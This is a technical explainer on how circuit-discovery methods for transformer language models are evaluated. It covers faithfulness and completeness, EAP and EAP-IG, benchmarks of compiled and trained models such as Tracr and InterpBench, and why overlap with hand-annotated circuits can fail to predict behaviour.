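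"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a simpler IOI circuit that leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and a few other heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes of heads readily showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the full circuit.

Minimality requires every component to matter under some condition. Removing one component of a redundant pair changes nothing while the other still works, so Wang and colleagues first knock out a set $K$ and then look at the effect of removing the component $v$ as well:

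$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the IOI circuit had a set $K$ that made this effect at least 1% of the model's logit difference, though some heads barely reached that threshold.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out which connections each criterion can miss. They treat a circuit as a combination of AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need any one of them, and ADDER gates, which sum them. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness keeps every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. Searching for a small, faithful circuit therefore tends to discard redundant routes.

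Chen and colleagues test completeness with less computation than Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the model and checking that the model can no longer do the task. This test has the opposite weakness. Cutting one input disables an AND gate, so the smallest circuit that passes needs only one edge into each AND gate and may not work by itself. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by searching twice, once by corrupting a clean run and once by restoring a corrupted one, and combining the results.

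Hanna and colleagues accept that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. Ranking edges by absolute score helps, but they could not show that their circuits are complete. Wang and colleagues' test for completeness takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which random knockouts make sense. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with an annotated circuit could measure completeness if the annotation were itself complete, but they would prefer a measure that needs no annotation, since the annotations may be wrong.

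### Finding more faithful circuits

Once faithfulness is the goal, EAP has an obvious weakness. It judges an edge by the gradient on the clean prompt, and that gradient can be close to zero even when corrupting the edge would change the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

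which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Let the clean value be 2 and the corrupted value 0. Corrupting the input lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that looks only there concludes that the input doesn't matter. In transformers, one cause is saturated attention, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues discuss in *AtP* (2024). When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small nudge hardly changes where it attends, though a large change might redirect it completely.

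Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in the input, −2, gives −1, which equals the change in the output.

They designed this method to find which parts of an *input* matter. Hanna and colleagues adapted it to the edges inside a model and called the result EAP-IG. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the lists of vectors that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two, moving in equal steps from near the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and computes the gradient each time. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

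$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

where $M$ is the task score, and $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the node's clean and corrupted outputs. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary EAP. The blends correspond to no real sentence, since a vector halfway between "John" and "Sally" is not a word, but the model can still process them. The blended runs also give KL divergence a usable gradient, so EAP-IG, unlike EAP, can use it as the score.

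Integrated gradients usually take between 20 and 300 steps. Hanna and colleagues tried from 2 to 50 on three tasks and found that every setting above 2 gave similarly high faithfulness. They chose 5 to leave a margin. They suggest that a few steps may be enough because clean and corrupted prompts are close together, unlike a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. They also suspect that the average need not be accurate. In the example above, five steps give −0.8 instead of −1, which is still enough to identify the input as important. A cruder method, which averaged only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts, did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks they studied. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from taking gradients somewhere other than the clean prompt.

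After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues build a circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node that receives no input from within the circuit. They aim for circuits that have 1–2% of the model's edges and are at least 85% faithful.

Their comparison covered six tasks in GPT-2 small: IOI, Greater-Than, Gender-Bias, Capital–Country ("Tirana, the capital of"), subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet"), and Hypernymy, where the model must name a category ("diamonds, and other"). They also built circuits by patching every edge directly.

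| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; direct patching quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | EAP and EAP-IG trail direct patching up to 500 edges, but still exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–Country | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
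| Hypernymy | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP about half as faithful |

EAP fails on subject–verb agreement largely because it gives too low a score to the edge between the token input and the first MLP. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit have no input, so pruning removes them. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning left nothing in the circuit.

The most awkward result for EAP-IG is on IOI, the most studied task, where it did no better than EAP. It fell behind direct patching there when the score was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence beat direct patching, but Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have done so by missing important heads that lower the score.

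EAP-IG agreed with direct patching better than EAP did on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its advantage does not come from generally better estimates of what patching would do, since its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's and its ranking of all the edges was further from direct patching's.

Later researchers have refined the estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in single-gradient estimates to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and correct for it with a second-order term. A five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Wu and colleagues still call EAP-IG the state of the art, but change how it averages gradients. EAP-IG weights every step equally, whereas their method weights each gradient by how far the edge's signal moved during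 that step. The resulting circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's, and vary by the same amount or less when the prompts are resampled.

Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG was again ahead wherever the methods differed noticeably. Direct patching took too much compute to include, and they used only 100 prompts per task because measuring faithfulness had become the slowest step. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same procedure to three newer models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, to find the circuits that handle the distinction between living and non-living things. For each model, the researchers tried circuits with more and more edges and kept the first to reach 85% faithfulness.

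## The case for models with a known circuit

Some researchers agree that a discovery method should find the right components, but don't trust people to identify them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that nobody knows the true circuits of the models that researchers most want to understand. Hand annotation is laborious and may be wrong. Before relying on faithfulness, researchers would have to show that the test can distinguish true circuits from false ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore build the model, so that researchers know its circuit before they apply any discovery method.

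### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer components. An elementwise operation computes something separately at each position, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation uses a rule to select which positions each position reads from, then averages their values, as an attention head does.

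Their main example is a program that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three operations. The first marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

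Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations. It then lists every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-designed templates, and arranges these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and writes out the weights. The fraction program needs one MLP and one attention head. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because the architecture requires the two kinds of layer to alternate.

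This model's circuit follows from the program, so nobody has to search for it. But unlike in a trained model, most of the weights and activations are zero. Trained networks are also thought to pack many features into shared dimensions, which is called superposition, whereas Tracr keeps every variable separate. The algorithm can therefore be read directly from the residual stream, and a discovery method might do well only because it exploits this simple structure. Tracr also omits layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language models apply throughout. RASP can't express computations that raise or lower the probability of a token, which is what the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers do. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

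They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The fraction model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). It seemed to have switched from storing each token's target position with one dimension per possible position to storing it as a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the model, even though only the projection had been trained.

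### Training a model to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with the weights of a trained network and the circuit of a compiled one. They started from interchange intervention training, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced to give a network a chosen causal structure. In this case, it uses a compiled model and a new transformer, and researchers assign each component of the compiled model's circuit to a component of the new one. Each training step then works as follows:

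1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and one component of the compiled circuit.
2. Run the compiled model on the base, but give the chosen component the output it would have on the source.
3. Run the new model on the base, and make the same swap in the corresponding component.
4. Adjust the new model's weights to bring its output closer to the compiled model's.

The swap is the same operation as resampling ablation, but here it is used to train a model rather than test a circuit. In the fraction task, suppose the base is "x a c x", the source is "a x x a", and the chosen component is the MLP that marks each "x". The source's marks are 0, 1, 1, 0, so after the swap the compiled model outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new model learns to give the same output after the same swap, which pushes its MLP to carry the marks and its attention head to average them.

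Write $I(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when component $V$ carries its value from source $s$. If $H$ is the compiled model, $L$ the new one, and $\pi(V)$ the component of $L$ assigned to $V$, the training minimizes

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big( I(H, b, s, V),\; I(L, b, s, \pi(V)) \big)$$

The training never interferes with components of $L$ that have no counterpart in the circuit, which leaves a loophole. Gupta and colleagues consider a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. That node could compute $3x + 2$ while the second adds $x$ and the third subtracts it. The network would give the right answer after every swap in the training, yet replacing the output of either extra node would change the result, so the answer key would omit two of the three nodes that affect the output.

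The "strict" version closes the loophole with another term. It picks a component $U$ outside the circuit, gives it its value from the source, and penalizes the model if the output moves away from $y_b$, the correct answer for the base:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big( y_b,\; I(L, b, s, U) \big)$$

A third term trains the model to give the right answer when nothing has been swapped. In models trained without the strict term, some components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With the strict term, resampling any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in each of the 16 program-based models Gupta and colleagues studied, and almost none in most of them.

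The benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 models. Gupta and colleagues took 59 of the programs from TracrBench, an existing collection, and had GPT-4 write 26 more. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords, and labelling tokens as rare or common. The remaining model performs a simplified version of IOI. Its three-step circuit detects the repeated name, inhibits it, and raises the logits of the other names. (MIB, a later benchmark, also includes a constructed IOI model.) Each layer has up to four attention heads, more than the programs need, so that a discovery method has irrelevant heads to reject.

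To check how realistic the models were, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers of the same size on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the fraction task, the KL divergence between the compiled model's weight distribution and the ordinary model's was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the strictly trained model. They also ran ACDC on each kind of model at many thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Across thresholds, the strictly trained models' accuracies correlated with the ordinary models' at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. Both checks suggest that InterpBench is a better testing ground than Tracr alone. But the ordinary models were also tiny and did a single task each, so the comparison can't show that InterpBench's models resemble a pretrained language model.

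### How the discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 program-based models and computed the area under each method's edge-level ROC curve. ACDC did best overall. For each other method, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method. A value of 0.5 would mean ACDC had no advantage.

| Compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
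|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude from the third row that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. With only 16 tasks, a safer conclusion is that the test didn't detect a difference between them.

EAP came last, although Syed and colleagues had found that it outperformed ACDC on annotated circuits. Gupta and colleagues inspected the models and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained each model until it made no errors on the validation data. The small gradients at the clean prompt gave EAP little information, but they did not hurt EAP-IG. The result confirms a weakness of EAP, though how far it fell behind may depend a good deal on how these models were trained.

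### Why a known program does not fix one set of edges

The main difficulty with this approach comes from the fraction program, which circuit researchers call X-Proportion. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the compiled model of this program and on another that reverses its input. On both, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the failure to the known circuit used to score ACDC's results.

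The X-Proportion model's attention head needs marks from the MLP that show which tokens are "x". It also needs each token's position, which it gets directly from the input and uses to identify which tokens came earlier. Conmy and colleagues included the edge from the input to the head in their annotated circuit. Resampling replaces the signal on this edge with its value from another prompt. Because token positions are the same in every prompt, this doesn't change the output. Zero ablation sets the signal to zero, which removes the positions and stops the head from doing its job, so the edge is necessary under this test but not under resampling.

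ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP had all searched for circuits using resampling or an approximation to it, and had been scored lower for omitting an edge that resampling can't detect. Miller and colleagues defined a new reference circuit containing only the edges that matter under resampling. They also modified Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on individual edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then perfectly recovered the circuits for X-Proportion and for reversing the input.

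In this case, everyone agrees about the program and can inspect every weight, but they disagree about whether working out the positions is part of the task. The edge belongs in the circuit if it is, but not if the task is only to count the "x" tokens with the positions already given. Knowing the program doesn't settle this, because the program describes everything the model computes, whereas a circuit contains only what matters to some contrast. Researchers choose that contrast when they choose the prompts and the ablation. An answer key for a constructed model therefore needs to specify the ablation it assumes.

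The same goes for InterpBench, where the strict training makes components outside the circuit inert only under resampling. Such a component can still contribute a constant that the rest of the model relies on, so zeroing the component does damage. In a model that compares the frequency of opening and closing tokens, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

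Mean ablation can also distort a model's outputs when it is applied to everything outside the circuit at once. In InterpBench's own version of the fraction task, none of the outputs then stayed within 0.05 of their original values, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. By this test the known circuit is unfaithful. Gupta and colleagues suspect that ablating so many components together pushes the model into states it never normally reaches. Training may also have allowed the outside components to compensate for one another, because it disturbed them only one at a time. To discourage this in 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues disturbed a random selection of outside components together. In the earlier models, it is hard to tell whether such errors come from the ablation or from a mistake in the known circuit.

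The choice of nodes also matters. Most discovery methods treat a head's query, key and value inputs separately, but the strict training controls only the head as a whole, so the trained model may use a different input from the one expected from the program. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a method finds any of its parts.

These ambiguities are easier to handle than errors in an annotated circuit. Miller and colleagues had the program that the model implements, so they could explain exactly why the methods disagreed with the reference circuit and could write a better one. Nobody can do this for IOI in GPT-2 small, because the program it implements is unknown.

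### Whether the results carry over to pretrained models

InterpBench's models are tiny and each performs one algorithmic task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. Their circuits are also much easier to distinguish from the rest of the model. In 11 of the 16 program-based models, resampling any node in the circuit changed essentially every output. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, resampling a node in the annotated IOI circuit changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside. This may mean that the annotation is wrong, or that GPT-2 spreads the work over redundant components. If redundancy is the reason, a method could do well on InterpBench without being able to handle redundancy, the main complication in real models.

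Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is useful as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple model won't find one in a large one. This is reasonable for most failures, but Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. EAP may be one such method, if its low scores come from unusually small gradients. So a failure on constructed models is good evidence against a method only when the cause isn't specific to how those models were built.

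A larger and more varied set of constructed models would help. Tan and colleagues tried to produce one in 2026 because they needed many different circuits to train and test their graph neural network. They tried the strict training on 30 more TracrBench programs. One program took too long to compile, and in 21 cases the trained model failed to reproduce its program's behaviour, which left 8 new models.

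Tan and colleagues also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 program-based models they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of 8 others. Many of the programs apply a function to each number separately, and the same MLP can compute a square or a cube, so different programs can have the same edges. They removed these 48 duplicates, a defective model and two others, then added their own 8, for a total of 41. They used 25 for training and 16 for testing. The largest test model had 1,520 edges, compared with roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

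They reran the five methods from Gupta and colleagues' comparison on the 16 test models. The table shows the median results when each method could return no more edges than the known circuit contains.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 0.50 | 0.36 |

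EAP is no longer far behind, so its poor result in the earlier comparison depended on the choice of tasks and score. More importantly, even the best methods typically missed about 40% of the circuit in models built to make it easy to find. Measuring only faithfulness would have hidden some of these differences. The circuits from Subnetwork Probing on edges were almost as faithful as ACDC's when averaged over a range of circuit sizes, but they matched the known circuits less well.

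Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to constructed models. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, and suggest that future work on real transformers use measures like faithfulness.

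## Does a circuit that matches the annotation behave like the model?

On Tan and colleagues' constructed models, some circuits were about equally faithful but matched the known circuit to different degrees. A circuit can also contain nearly everything in the annotation and still fail at the task. From the circuits that EAP finds for IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest one with at least 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, so it did no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. On Greater-Than, the smallest EAP circuit to reach 90% was 51% faithful.

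Part of the explanation may be that counting nodes is a lenient way to measure overlap. A node belongs to a circuit if any of its edges do, so a circuit can include a head without the connections that the head needs. The IOI annotation also leaves out the MLPs, and Hanna and colleagues ignored them when they measured overlap on that task, but the faithfulness test corrupts every MLP edge outside the circuit. However, the Greater-Than annotation includes MLPs, and about half of the behaviour was still missing there.

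### How one missing component can matter so much

Suppose a model does a task through a chain of ten nodes. The first node reads the input, each later node reads only the output of the one before it, and the last node writes to the logits. A discovery method returns every node except the first. Its precision is 100%, and its recall and intersection over union are both 90%.

When researchers test this circuit's faithfulness, the second node receives the first node's value on the corrupted prompt. Each remaining node then computes its corrupted output and passes it on, down to the logits. The final score equals the score on the corrupted prompt, so faithfulness is zero. The nine remaining nodes work just as they do in the model, but none receives any information from the clean prompt.

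The effect of losing a node depends on how the nodes connect. If ten nodes read the input in parallel rather than forming a chain, and each contributes a tenth of the score, losing one removes only a tenth of the behaviour. Adding nodes that do nothing lowers the overlap with the annotation but leaves the behaviour unchanged.

| Circuit tested | Overlap with the true circuit (IoU) | Faithfulness |
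|---|---|---|
| Chain of ten without its first node | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ten parallel nodes without one of them | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole chain plus ten idle nodes | 0.5 | 1 |

Losing any other node would break the chain just as badly. In a transformer, every node has an edge to every later node, so the model isn't a pure chain, but the first MLP in GPT-2 small is almost a first link on some tasks.

Hanna and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in a real model, comparing the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG with the circuit from direct patching. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. Yet EAP's circuit was very unfaithful, while the other two scored well on faithfulness. The likely reason is that EAP's circuit lacks the edge from the token input to the first MLP. One edge is only 0.4% of a 250-edge circuit, so leaving it out hardly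 changes the overlap.

Hanna and colleagues first noticed the mismatch in the edge rankings. Because greedy construction and pruning both change which edges a circuit includes, they then checked that the mismatch also held for the finished circuits. The patching circuit isn't a human annotation, but comparing against an annotated circuit would have the same problem, because overlap counts crucial and trivial edges equally.

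Faithfulness and agreement with the manual circuit sometimes lead to the same conclusion about methods. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP and also recovered the manual circuit with better precision and recall. On IOI, the two methods levelled off at the same faithfulness and had similar precision and recall on edges.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Two annotated circuits are too few to show how closely overlap and faithfulness correlate in general. Hanna and colleagues got many more comparisons by pairing circuits for different tasks. They assumed that if the model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, each task's circuit should also work on the other.

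For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful. To run circuit A on task B, they gave the model B's clean prompts and corrupted every edge outside A, using B's corrupted prompts. Only A's list of edges carries over, not its activations. They then divided A's faithfulness on B by that of B's own circuit, so a score of 1 means that A does as well on B as B's own circuit does.

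Their original six tasks might not share any mechanisms, so they added three that probably would. Two are variants of Greater-Than, one about price ranges and one with a bare sequence of numbers, such as "1629, 1671, 1692, 1741, 17". The third, Country–Capital, reverses Capital–Country with prompts like "Albania, whose capital".

Every pair of circuits shared some nodes, with an intersection over union of at least about 0.25. Edge overlap was much lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15. Overlap was higher among the three Greater-Than tasks, at 0.6 or more for nodes and about 0.4 for edges, and between the two tasks about capitals. Circuits within these groups also worked well on each other's tasks, whereas most other pairs had a faithfulness near zero.

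Overall, overlap predicted cross-task faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. A straight-line fit from node overlap explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness ($R^2 = 0.74$), and one from edge overlap explained 70%. Using both together still explained 74%, so edge overlap added almost nothing.

This correlation supports measuring overlap, and we should expect some relationship because a circuit can't do a task without the components the task needs. But it probably overstates how well overlap predicts transfer. Many of the pairs have little overlap and no transfer, and a few are near-duplicates with a lot of both, partly because Hanna and colleagues added tasks to create such pairs. These two clusters would produce a high correlation even if overlap didn't predict transfer for the pairs between them.

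In between, overlap did predict poorly:

| Circuit | Task | Node overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Capital–Country | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Capital–Country | Hypernymy | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Greater-Than (price) | Greater-Than (sequence) | 0.64 | high |
| Greater-Than (sequence) | Greater-Than (price) | 0.64 | high |

Intersection over union has the same value whichever circuit comes first, so any prediction based on it must be the same in both directions. For Hypernymy and Capital–Country, the best prediction from any regression on this kind of overlap is about 0.4, which is wrong by 0.2 in each direction.

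A significance test doesn't help much either. Hanna and colleagues calculated how likely two circuits of the same sizes would be to share as many components if chosen at random from the model. Small random circuits share very few components, so two circuits can overlap significantly more than chance and still be useless on each other's tasks.

### Why recall does not fix it

The obvious fix is to use a directional measure such as recall, the share of task B's circuit that also appears in circuit A. If A has 900 edges, B has 300 and they share 270, the intersection over union is 0.29 in both directions, but A contains 90% of B while B contains only 30% of A.

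Hanna and colleagues tried this on their nine tasks. Recall did show that the Hypernymy circuit, which is much larger than the others, covers much of many of them. But it also made some pairs, including Greater-Than and Hypernymy, look more alike than their behaviour justified. A large circuit contains many of a small circuit's edges simply because it is large, and may still lack the one that matters. In the chain of ten, the circuit that fails completely has a recall of 90%.

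*Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports a case where one circuit containing another does match how they behave. The researchers trained a small encoder–decoder transformer on ten string-editing operations and found a circuit for each. The circuit for copying a string was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its ends could also copy, but the copying circuit could not do their tasks. However, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting in the same model overlapped more than most pairs did (0.36 to 0.42, against 0.20 to 0.30) but performed worse across tasks than other circuits.

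Recall also depends on direction only when the two circuits differ in size. If both have the same number of edges, each contains the same share of the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits of equal size, always the top 5% of a model's edges, and still found one-way transfer most often.

The experiments used variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit from one variant fell short of another variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

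| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median edge overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one of them does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

For comparison, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, and random sets of edges by 0.026. Overlap was somewhat lower when neither circuit transferred, but it did not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. Some failures were small. In one, the borrowed circuit was 92% faithful, while the variant's own circuit was 98%.

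Some drops in faithfulness were large. In one set of prompts, each prompt lists which of eight objects is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object was 93% faithful on those questions but only 27% faithful on questions about the eighth. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer better in this series. It fell steadily from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer weakened with it.

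### Different conclusions in larger models

The choice of measure can change the answer to a scientific question. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, asked whether models handle the form of language, such as grammar, separately from skills like reasoning and recalling facts. They found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the circuits in both ways.

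| Pairs of tasks | Median edge overlap (IoU) | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits hardly distinguishes formal tasks from functional ones, and when the researchers grouped tasks with similar overlaps, the groups mixed the two kinds. When they instead grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into the same group. The evidence for a division between formal and functional tasks is still modest, because even circuits for the same kind of task typically recovered little more than a tenth of each other's behaviour.

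Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more agreement between circuit overlap and behavior. The circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words overlapped more than most pairs and behaved similarly when run on other tasks. In other cases, the two measures sometimes disagreed. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few high-impact edges may support several tasks. If so, low overlap would not show that the mechanisms are independent. Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable.

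These newer results extend the case against overlap to current architectures only indirectly, because they compare automatically discovered circuits with one another, not with annotations. The direct evidence that a circuit can match an annotation and fail to behave like the model comes from two tasks, one discovery method and one model, GPT-2 small. When Hanna and colleagues moved to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B in 2024, they repeated their faithfulness comparison but not their overlap study.

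Cross-task faithfulness scores can also be misleading. *Circuit Compositions* uses a different measure of faithfulness, which cannot exceed 1. Its copying circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, averaged over the whole output, but much of a swapped string is the same as a copied one. On only the tokens where the right answers differ, the circuit scored 0.01.

Circuit size can also make results misleading. Kisako and colleagues found that a circuit for spelling out an arithmetic expression could also do arithmetic reasonably well when it contained a fixed 2.5% of the model's edges. This transfer weakened when they kept only as many edges as the spelling task needed for 85% faithfulness, so the larger circuit's success at arithmetic probably came from edges that the spelling task didn't need.

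### Weighting overlap by importance

The problem comes from counting all edges equally, so Hanna and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a measure that accounts for each edge's importance might avoid it. They mentioned a weighted graph edit distance, which adds up the differences between the scores that two circuits give each edge. Comparing circuits with annotated ones this way would require researchers to publish edge scores with their annotated circuits, which Hanna and colleagues encourage.

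*Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), which is about editing how models reason, uses a related measure to compare circuits. If $w_A(e)$ and $w_B(e)$ are the sizes of edge $e$'s estimated effects in circuits A and B, with zero for an edge that a circuit lacks, the weighted overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_e \min\big(w_A(e),\, w_B(e)\big)}{\sum_e \max\big(w_A(e),\, w_B(e)\big)}$$

Weighted overlap is the same as ordinary intersection over union when every edge has a weight of 1. If a reference circuit has 250 edges, one of them 50 times as important as each of the others, and a method misses only that one, ordinary overlap is 249/250, or 0.996. Weighted overlap is 249/299, or about 0.83, which at least shows that something substantial is missing.

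But 0.83 would still be far too high if the circuit's faithfulness were zero. In the chain of ten, weighting makes no difference. Corrupting any one node destroys the whole behaviour, so all ten get the same score and the overlap remains 0.9. Adding up scores for individual components doesn't capture that each of these nodes is useless without the others. Weighting should therefore help most when components contribute separately and unequally.

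Comparing circuits by their edge scores is also difficult. In their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues ran pilot experiments with weighted edit distance and with cosine similarity between lists of edge scores, and got very similar values for every pair of circuits. They attribute this to EAP and EAP-IG, which rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect. EAP weights would be unreliable for subject–verb agreement, since EAP underrates the edge that the task's circuit needs. Direct patching would give better weights, but it is slow, especially on large models.

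Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness already serves most of the purpose of a weighted measure, because including an edge with a large effect should raise it more than including one with a small effect. They also acknowledge that it rises mainly when a circuit includes components that help with the task, so a circuit may score well because it leaves out components that lower the score. Overlap is therefore still useful as a check on completeness, though the number alone can mislead. A circuit with every annotated IOI head except the two Negative Name Movers has a recall of 24/26, or 92%, and seeing which heads are missing requires comparing the circuit's heads with the annotated list.

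## Can hand-annotated circuits serve as an answer key?

Checking a circuit's heads against an annotated list only helps if the list is right. Since 2024, researchers have tested the published circuits themselves, and the results have varied widely. Some problems come from the original studies, and others arose when later researchers turned those studies into lists of edges.

### What an annotation records

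ACDC automates the patching that people do when they find a circuit by hand, so on IOI the manual search and the automated one were much the same experiment. Both took their replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names. The manual search also involves some judgement because, as Conmy and colleagues note, people repeat it with slightly different prompts or nodes until they are satisfied with the explanation.

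An annotated circuit is partly the record of an earlier behavioural test. A head is in the IOI circuit because corrupting it changed the logit difference enough on certain prompts. This weakens the claim that overlap with it is a check independent of faithfulness. If patching misled the annotators, an automated method that relies on patching may make the same mistake, and the two circuits will still agree.

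Overlap and faithfulness are different tests, though. Wang and colleagues mostly patched heads one at a time, whereas a faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Heads that matter individually may not work as a group, so the patching results did not guarantee the finished circuit's 87% score.

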